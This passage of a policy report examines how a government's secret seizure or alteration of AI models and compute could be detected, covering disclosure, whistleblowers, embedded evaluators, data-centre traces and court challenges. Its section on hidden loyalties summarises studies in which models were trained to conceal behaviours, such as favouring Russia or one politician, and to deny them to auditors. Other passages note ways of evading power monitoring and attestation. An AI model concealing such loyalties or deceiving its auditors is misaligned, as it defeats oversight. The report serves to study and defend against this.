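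They are smaller when the order is visible anyway. Anyone who tried to use Fable on the night of 12 June knew that something was wrong, so Commerce's silence hid the government's reasons from the public but did not hide the event from foreign intelligence services. The register could also name the legal power used without describing the technical fault. Telling a committee in confidence is also different from publishing, and the intelligence committees already hold secrets more damaging than a chip reservation. Members sometimes leak, but so do executive officials, as the Nvidia story shows.

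People often suggest official statistics as a compromise, and these work for invention secrecy orders because thousands are in force and a total identifies nobody. But there are only about five leading American AI developers. If the government reported one secret order in a quarter, reporters would call each company, and the one that refused to comment might reveal that it had received the order.

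## What companies and their employees can reveal

A developer that receives a government order knows about it before Congress does. Its lawyers read the order, and its engineers must change the model or copy the weights. If the order concerns computing power, technicians at a cloud provider reassign the machines, or sales staff at a chip maker move one customer ahead of another. Any of these people could reveal a seizure, but few have a duty to do so, and American law protects only some of the people who reveal one.

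### Statements, reports, filings and canaries

A public statement is the fastest channel, and a company normally decides for itself whether to make one. Anthropic could speak out in February and June because neither the procurement laws nor the export control law generally bars a company from discussing an order it receives. The DPA has no general ban either. A developer that says nothing about an unclassified order of this kind has probably chosen to stay silent.

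Secrecy rules cover classified contracts, invention secrecy orders and national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records. A federal appeals court upheld the gag on these letters in 2017, partly because recipients can ask for a judge's review. A gagged company can still act in ways its customers will notice. In 2013 Ladar Levison closed his encrypted email service, Lavabit, and told users he could not legally explain why. Court records later showed that the FBI had demanded the service's encryption keys.

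Many technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish regular reports on government requests, which mostly count demands for customers' data. A 2015 law lets companies report national security demands only in ranges. One option starts at 0–249, so a company reporting that range may have received 200 demands or none. Twitter sued to publish exact figures, including zeros, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

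The legal basis for some of these demands is in doubt. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad, lapsed on 12 June. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect surveillance to continue under existing certifications until March 2027. An order to retrain a model or hand over its weights need not involve customer data, so a report that accurately counts demands for customer data could omit it. Developers could add a separate line for such orders to their reports now.

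Listed companies have firmer disclosure duties, which Anthropic took on with its November share sale. They must report certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days, and describe important risks and lawsuits in their regular reports. A government order is not on the list of events, but it may cause one that is, such as the end of a major contract. Companies also file voluntarily when silence could mislead investors. Nvidia did so in August 2022, five days after learning from the government that it needed a licence to sell its best chips to China. Investors thus learned of the restriction before the Commerce Department had published any rule.

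The usual test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. An order that stopped a product would probably meet that test, but a month's use of 60,000 chips at normal prices might not, and a change to a model's training might cost the company nothing. SEC rules also keep classified information out of filings. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to a secret order to an AI developer.

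A warrant canary is a regular statement that no secret order has arrived, and readers treat its disappearance as a sign that one has. Reddit stated in its report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter. It left that statement out of the next year's report, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. A developer could publish a more useful canary each month, stating that no government had required it to hand over weights or change a model's behaviour.

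A canary is a company's published statement that it has received no secret order, which it removes if one arrives. The legal theory is that the government may forbid a company to speak but may not force it to lie. Officials could answer that deliberately removing the statement discloses the order as clearly as announcing it, and no American court has settled the point. Canaries are also unreliable, since a new lawyer may delete the statement out of caution, and a company that wants to please the executive may keep publishing it after receiving an order.

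### Which employees the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It covers employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The report must concern a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

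If officials told a developer to train a model that puts the president's directives above the law, SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer on the training team who reported it. Her job is not to handle safety incidents, a model's obedience to one official does not obviously count as a catastrophe under the Act, and the company would say it was following a lawful federal order. An older section of California's Labor Code would help her more. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about conduct she reasonably believes breaks state or federal law. She would not have to prove the breach, but she would need to identify a law the conduct seemed to violate.

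That requirement has been a problem for AI employees before. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover the dangers they feared, because those dangers were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

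The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. Permitted recipients include members of Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

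Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state channel. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, as reported in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress did not preserve the California attorney general's role, an employee could lose the one official named in SB 53 who works for neither the company nor the federal government.

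Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would do much to protect a technician at a firm that only rents out machines, though such technicians may see the clearest evidence of a seizure. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave journalists and privacy lawyers documents about a locked room in San Francisco where, he said, the company was copying internet traffic for the National Security Agency. Customers sued AT&T, but in 2008 Congress gave telecoms companies immunity, and the suits against them failed.

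### Channels that lead back to the executive

The "federal authority" an employee reports to under SB 53 may be the department that issued the order. If Commerce secretly told a developer to withhold a model, an employee could report this to the Justice Department, but both departments answer to the president. The federal bill has a similar weakness in how it handles retaliation. An employee punished by the company would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

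Employees who do classified work have fewer ways to disclose what they know. An employee who gives secret documents to a reporter risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no public-interest defence. Another law protects defence contractors' staff who report serious misconduct to Congress or an inspector general, but it excludes work for intelligence agencies. Staff on intelligence contracts can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The head of the agency then has seven days to send the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees.

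In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department, which told him he did not have to forward it to Congress. Congress received the complaint about six weeks after the officer filed it, and only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. Trump removed the inspector general the following April.

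The choice of recipient affects both the employee's safety and what happens next:

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or board | Refuse, negotiate or sue | May already have agreed to the order |
| Federal agency or inspector general | Investigate with access to official records | Answers to the executive |
| Congress | Hear classified evidence, hold hearings, change the law | Slow; the majority may support the president |
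| California attorney general | Investigate and sue the company | Cannot cancel a federal order or demand classified files |
| Court | Suspend the order | An employee usually has no right to challenge an order to her employer |
| Press | Publish within hours | SB 53 gives the source no protection |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is probably the best first recipient for an unclassified order, since the president cannot dismiss him and he has shown he will confront a developer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he sued OpenAI in November and cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A cleared congressional committee is the better recipient for classified material. The Constitution protects legislators who disclose secrets in their legislative work, but not the person who supplied them.

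The press has been the most effective channel so far, because it exposed the reported talks about using the Defense Production Act against Nvidia's board when no official channel did. But newspapers are better able to publish a leak than to protect the person who leaked it. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but the government still prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked them. A judge dismissed the case against him because of government misconduct.

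Even an employee with legal protection may struggle to prove retaliation. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Balesni as saying former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Whoever is right about the dismissals, that fear would discourage people from reporting a government order.

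### Making silent compliance harder

A company can arrange its work so that it cannot obey a secret demand without many people knowing. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. If the limit were 10 megabits a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take more than 18 days unless someone raised the limit, and raising it would leave a record.

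These controls are designed to stop thieves, but a chief executive who wants to comply can tell staff to approve the transfer. Requiring more approvals still raises the chance that somebody objects. If five people must approve and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping quiet, there is about a 33% chance that all five will. The real chance of silence would probably be higher, because the same lawyers would advise all five and the same secrecy order might bind them. Requiring one approval from somebody the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as an independent director, would help.

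A company could also require managers to tell the full board within a day about any government demand to hand over weights, change a model's training or cut off customers. The minutes would then record who agreed to what. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes. The rule would fail if officials classified the demand and the directors had no clearance, or if the directors were themselves under pressure, as at Nvidia.

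If a company publishes its rules on a model's use, outsiders can notice when those rules change. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, and The Intercept reported the change within days. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Researchers can test the public version of Claude against that text but not a version that only officials use, so the company should say publicly whether its government models follow different rules.

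### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms and reports that both developers had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November.

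| Developer and evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people with company hardware, offices and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert oversight | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
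| OpenAI: METR | Records of its largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | A few models and selected internal tests for six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the evaluators; no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has therefore started to carry out its pledge with one evaluator, while its other arrangements are more limited. OpenAI has not yet met Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that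 no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. It points out that the researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Longer placements should reduce the need to delegate.

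A separate METR review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what an evaluator with good access can and cannot tell the public. On 5 November, it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. METR was still free to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning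 threshold.

None of these evaluators is looking for government interference, and several of the limits on what they can see or publish would hide it. At Anthropic, lawyers would handle a federal order, and their advice would be privileged. Records of how an agency used Claude might count as customer data. Transluce could not publish its results on a model that OpenAI had built for internal use at the government's request. Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it about such a request unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

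Evaluators' right to describe these limits may be the most useful part of the agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover. If a developer suddenly refused evaluators access to a model they had been studying, their next report could record the refusal even if nobody could publish the reason. Developers could strengthen this right by letting evaluators ask, as a standard question, whether any government has required a change to the model, and publish whether the company answered.

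### Reasons to stay silent

A company that sells to the government could lose a lot of business by exposing what the government is doing. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telecoms company Qwest, said that the National Security Agency withheld contracts after he refused in early 2001 to join a surveillance program he thought was illegal. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges. The judge excluded the classified evidence he wanted to use, and a jury convicted him in 2007, so no court decided whether the agency had punished Qwest. An executive considering a similar refusal today would also have to weigh what happened to Anthropic.

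Cloud companies may have even less reason to disclose a seizure, since the government pays them for the machines it takes. Staying silent is riskier for an AI developer if its users notice a change, but they would see no change if officials used a separate, secret version.

Companies that do speak have their own interests. When Anthropic disputed the danger from Fable in June, it was also trying to get the model back on sale. A leaked order cannot show who is right in such a dispute. A lawsuit can produce better evidence because it puts private emails before a judge, as Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco did.

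## Technical evidence of who is using models and compute

Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see only what the companies allow. Data centres also produce evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk, such as waste heat, electricity use, invoices and records of which job ran on which machine. Most of this evidence is collected for billing or security, so it only partly shows whether officials have taken over some chips or changed a model.

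| Trace | What it measures | Who holds it | How it fails | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Buildings, cooling, generators | Image sellers, local authorities, research groups | Rarely shows who uses the site | In use |
| Electricity meters | Power drawn by the whole site | The utility and the owner | The total may not move when the user changes | In use for billing; meters that recognise training exist only in research |
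| Chip sales and location checks | Who bought chips and where they are | Chip makers and buyers | Cannot show who is using a chip | Sales records in use; location checks cover some chips |
| Cloud metering | Chip-hours per account | The cloud company and its customer | A company need not bill itself | In use for billing; reports to outsiders only proposed |
| Tamper-evident logs | Whether anyone altered past records | The operator, with fingerprints held elsewhere | Nobody may have recorded the event | In use in ordinary computing; proposed for AI oversight |
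| Attestation | Which software a machine is running | The operator and anyone it lets check | Physical attacks; machines outside the scheme | In use for some private cloud services; unproven for AI oversight |
| Published fingerprints | Whether a model or its instructions changed | Anyone | A separate secret version | Common for open models; no standard practice for closed ones |

### What outsiders can see

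Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers look for cooling units outside the building or on its roof, in combination with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Air-quality permits often give the number and size of the generators. Thermal images from drones can help show when a site has started running.

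These sources are good evidence of a site's capacity but poor evidence of who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Cloud companies often keep their deals with developers secret. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026 (90% interval: 30% to 79%), and it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

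Epoch AI publishes its findings, but some better-resourced observers do not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a similar model to companies. Either group might notice troops or new fences around a data centre, but would not notice officials logging in from an office in Washington.

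Chip makers know who first bought their chips but can lose track of them after that. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* gives one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US government efforts to stop the smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is much less compute than OpenAI alone uses.

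The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers want to attach this and similar proposals to the annual defence bill. Location checks can help catch smugglers, but they would rarely reveal that a government had seized chips in its own country, because the chips would stay where they were.

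### Thirty thousand chips for a month

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and its servers, networking and cooling use more. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the other hardware and by 1.14 for the rest of the building, which gives about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, the site can run about 71,000 chips. Suppose customers keep nearly all of them busy, and officials then quietly take 30,000 for 30 days through a rated order or a private request to the owner.

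Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. The officials could therefore use 42% of one medium-sized site to do a training run about 1.5 times as large as GPT-4's.

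They could not train a leading model of 2026 this way. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok-3, a model from early 2025, is about 15 times the whole diversion. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. But officials who had obtained the weights of a good model could retrain it with a small fraction of the original compute, or simply run it. At 64 chips a copy, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, 30,000 chips could run about 470 copies, which could analyse a great deal of surveillance data.

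Very little of this would be visible from outside. The 30,000 chips account for 42 of the site's 100 megawatts, but they were drawing roughly that much for their previous users, so the electricity bill would hardly change. Satellite images would show the same cooling units, and the sales records would still list the same owner. Power use would clearly jump if the chips had been idle, but few companies leave so many expensive chips unused.

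A faster electricity meter might pick up part of the change. In training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, which gives the site's power use a regular rhythm that serving customers does not produce. A utility that records average use every 15 minutes would miss this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and their method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% rate of false alarms. When they simulated operators who tried to disguise their training, the method still caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small experiments, the only disguise that worked required roughly two to four times as much compute for training.

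These results are promising, but nobody has yet reproduced them at a real data centre, and other workloads with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment of power data in general, because an observer without other information may be unable to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Even a perfect detector would show only that a site had begun training. It would not identify who ordered the training, and it would miss officials who used the chips to run a finished model, because the site was already serving models before they arrived.

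### Records inside the data centre

The diversion would be clearer in the cloud company's own records. The company meters chip-hours for billing, and the officials would use 21.6 million of them in the month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that providers already collect most of the basic information that oversight would require. It also describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

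If the threshold were 10^26 operations, as in California's SB 53, the officials' 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to reach it. A warning set at a quarter of the threshold would go off after about 24 days. One set at half would never go off, because the officials would finish before the roughly 48 days needed to reach it.

Metering works only if the company treats the officials as a customer. If it lends them its own machines, it could record their work as internal research. Two methods for detecting such work are still only proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which the operator would keep a register of every workload and show that the entries add up to the site's capacity, about 51 million chip-hours a month in this example. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that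 both sides trust, to check that it took place. Belfield describes a lighter check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with undeclared work, though the auditor learns nothing about its content.

An operator could also edit its records afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes an entry from last Tuesday, every later fingerprint changes too, and an outsider who kept Wednesday's fingerprint can see that the log no longer matches. Amazon's cloud service offers customers a version of this for their own account records, with a new signed fingerprint every hour. The method fails if the operator never recorded the event or recorded it falsely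 from the start. It also fails if no outsider kept a fingerprint, because the operator could then rebuild the entire log.

Attestation lets outsiders check what software a machine is running. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. Anyone who trusts the chip maker can then compare the fingerprint with a list of approved software. Apple has used attestation since 2024 for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. It publishes fingerprints of the server software in a public log, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers that can prove they are running a listed version. If a government made Apple run altered software on those servers, Apple would have to list it, so outsiders would at least see that a new version existed.

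Attestation has two weaknesses that matter in a seizure. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a person with inexpensive equipment and physical access, which officials occupying a building would have, could extract secret keys from up-to-date servers. Attestation also covers only the machines in the scheme, so officials could use others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider chip-based checks potentially the most exact way to verify how an operator uses its machines. But they think determined operators could probably get round both these checks and external monitoring devices until engineers solve many problems, including how to check that the chip has no back door.

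A fingerprint can also identify a model. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint completely, but nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, displays a fingerprint for each large file. A developer of closed models could publish fingerprints for every version it releases and for the version's written instructions. In May 2025 xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, began to publish Grok's instructions after what it described as an unauthorised change to them. Readers can compare successive versions of the instructions, but they have to take the company's word that the live chatbot uses the published text, which attestation could prove.

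Developers update their models often, so a new fingerprint is weak evidence of interference. Fingerprints may be more useful years after a suspected seizure, when an investigator who obtained a stored copy of a model could use its fingerprint to confirm which version the company had been running and when. This would not help if officials had used a separate, unlisted copy.

### Searching a model for a hidden loyalty

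An investigator who has the right copy of a model must still work out whom it serves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors can find hidden behaviours in models. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it when asked. Some versions flattered users or promoted themselves, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

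The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Auditor's access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| The most successful tool, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Average of all tools, on the versions easiest to audit | 51.3% |
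| Average of all tools, on the versions hardest to audit | 22.2% |

Tools that let the agent examine the model's internal workings helped with certain versions, but the best methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs did better overall. The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from useful evidence or followed a false lead. People may do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective, though that exercise involved a single model with a different kind of flaw.

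A real loyalty would be harder for an auditor to find. The agent in the study knew that every model had something to find, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. The researchers installed each behaviour with brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that developed over a long training run. On the other hand, the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more. The study also cannot show how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none, because all 56 models had one. That error rate would matter a great deal to anyone about to claim publicly that a government's model secretly served the president.

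In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician. Outside tests revealed nothing unless the testers knew which politician to ask about. An auditor worried about a head of state would know this, but detection stayed low even when testers had the name. Checks of the training data did better, but the developer holds that data and may itself be under pressure. A clean result from outside testing is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, and an auditor who has seen the training records can be more confident.

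Open obedience should be easier to find, because a tester can give the model a presidential order that conflicts with a statute and see which it follows. But the tester needs access to the version that officials use.

### Who should hold the evidence

Most research on monitoring compute concerns treaties, in which one government checks another. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, one of which is carried out by national intelligence agencies. These agencies are much less suited to monitoring the head of the government they serve than to monitoring a foreign government. Proposals for a government AI project have a similar problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports of dangerous capabilities to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team. All four could keep a report from everyone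 else, unless Congress had given the board or the auditors independent protection.

A serious objection to collecting such records is that an executive could use a register of every large cluster, with its owner, users and spare capacity, to choose what to seize. Epoch AI already publishes the location and approximate size of many of the biggest sites, so an official can find those without a register. Records of use are more sensitive. In the example, the official could use them to work out which 30,000 chips he could take with the fewest complaints, perhaps those used by a small start-up with no lawyers or by the owner's own researchers.

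Monitoring can also turn into control. Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight, which would give regulators a strong means of enforcement but also let a president withhold chips from a company he disliked. The Chip Security Act would let the government locate chips but not turn them off. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, one of the Act's co-sponsors, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. Foster wants to make smuggled chips useless. If the rule also applied inside the United States, whoever issued the licences could stop a data centre in Texas by letting one lapse, which export controls do not allow today.

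Baker and colleagues advise caution with any monitoring tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. Control of the records could also be divided. The Commerce Department needs to know where exported chips are, but it has much less reason to know who is using each machine in the United States, so a different body could hold that information.

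Cryptography can divide access to usage records more finely. A cloud company could encrypt its records and split the key among five holders, such as the company, the developer that rents the machines, the Government Accountability Office, a state attorney general and an independent auditor. Any three together could open the records, but no single holder could search them for a target or block an investigation. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's addresses, protects an important backup in a similar way. Seven people hold shares of a key, and five of them are needed to recover it.

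Such an arrangement would be slower. A government with good evidence that someone was secretly training a dangerous model might lose a day or more waiting for three holders to agree. An executive could also pressure the holders one at a time, and those who depended on federal contracts would probably give in first. Requiring four holders to agree instead of three would make abuse harder, but it would also let two frightened holders keep a real seizure hidden.

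A simpler step would be for the cloud company to publish a fingerprint of its complete usage log each day and keep the log itself private. This would give the executive no new information, including about which chips were free. If a court or a congressional committee later demanded the log for the month in question, it could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had rewritten the log since. The company might still have lied in the original entries, but it would have had to do so on the day, and the engineers who moved the 30,000 chips could contradict it.

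## Challenging a seizure in courts and legislatures

A court can order a cloud company to hand over its usage log only if someone brings a case that a judge may hear. In the federal courts, that person must show standing, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and that a ruling could repair.

### Who can sue

A company that receives an order almost always has standing to sue, and its customers may too. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) reports that Legion, a legal software firm, sued over the June export letter, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. Legion later dropped the case. Had it continued, the government could have argued that Commerce barred only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. Legion could have answered that Anthropic had no other practical way to obey.

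Employees usually cannot challenge an order to their employer, but the June letter may have created an exception. It barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models they worked on, so they suffered an injury separate from the company's.

A state can sue the federal government over its own losses, but not merely because its citizens are unhappy. Twelve states and five small businesses brought the suit that ended President Trump's emergency tariffs. A state university that lost a model it had paid for would be in much the same position as Legion.

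Challenges from customers and states matter because the company may prefer not to challenge a seizure itself. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that after Legion sued, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

Plaintiffs also have to choose the right court. A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Anthropic had to file two suits because only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under FASCSA, the 2018 procurement law. In the tariff litigation, two small firms won an injunction from a district judge in Washington, but the Supreme Court later threw out their case because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. Other plaintiffs had sued there, so the Court still struck down the tariffs. An AI company that made the same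 mistake could lose months if no one else had sued in the right court.

### Action beyond the statute

A plaintiff can argue that Congress never gave the executive the power it used. The most important recent example is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency, but the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this does not include imposing tariffs.

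Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a vast power must show that Congress clearly granted it. The government argued for exceptions for emergency laws and foreign affairs, but Roberts rejected both.

Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued in the principal dissent that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. A developer relying on the doctrine against a national security order could therefore expect three votes and would need two more from justices who did not apply it here.

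Roberts looked at whether any president had used the law this way before, how broad the claimed power was, and how much was at stake. Commerce has sent is-informed letters for years, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. The stakes were much lower than in the tariff case, where the government itself spoke of trillions of dollars. An order that switched off every frontier model, or claimed most of the country's AI chips, would come closer to those stakes.

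The doctrine is probably weaker against orders under the DPA. Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to tax, whereas presidents have some authority of their own over defence. Rozenshtein also points out that Congress wrote the DPA expressly to direct the economy. He thinks the doctrine helps a company more as the government's demand moves further from priority access to an existing product.

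The part of the tariff opinion that six justices joined may help developers more. The majority interpreted "regulate" partly from the eight verbs listed beside it in IEEPA. Judge Henderson used the same method in the Anthropic case when she argued that "manipulate" covers only deceptive or subversive acts. The Court's summary of the ruling also describes Dames & Moore, the Iran claims case, as "exceedingly narrow", so that case is harder to cite in defence of seizing a data centre. But the Court left in place the president's power to block foreigners' transactions.

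Winning a challenge under one statute may not stop the government from relying on another. The administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours of losing in court, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. After Judge Lin suspended one designation in March, Charlie Bullock told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought the company was no better off in practice. He added that her order could also be read as covering both designations.

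### Speech, fair procedure and payment

Anthropic's retaliation claim succeeded in San Francisco and failed in the D.C. Circuit because the judges disagreed about why officials had acted. Such a claim depends heavily on what officials wrote down, and the next administration to punish a developer may leave less written evidence of its motives.

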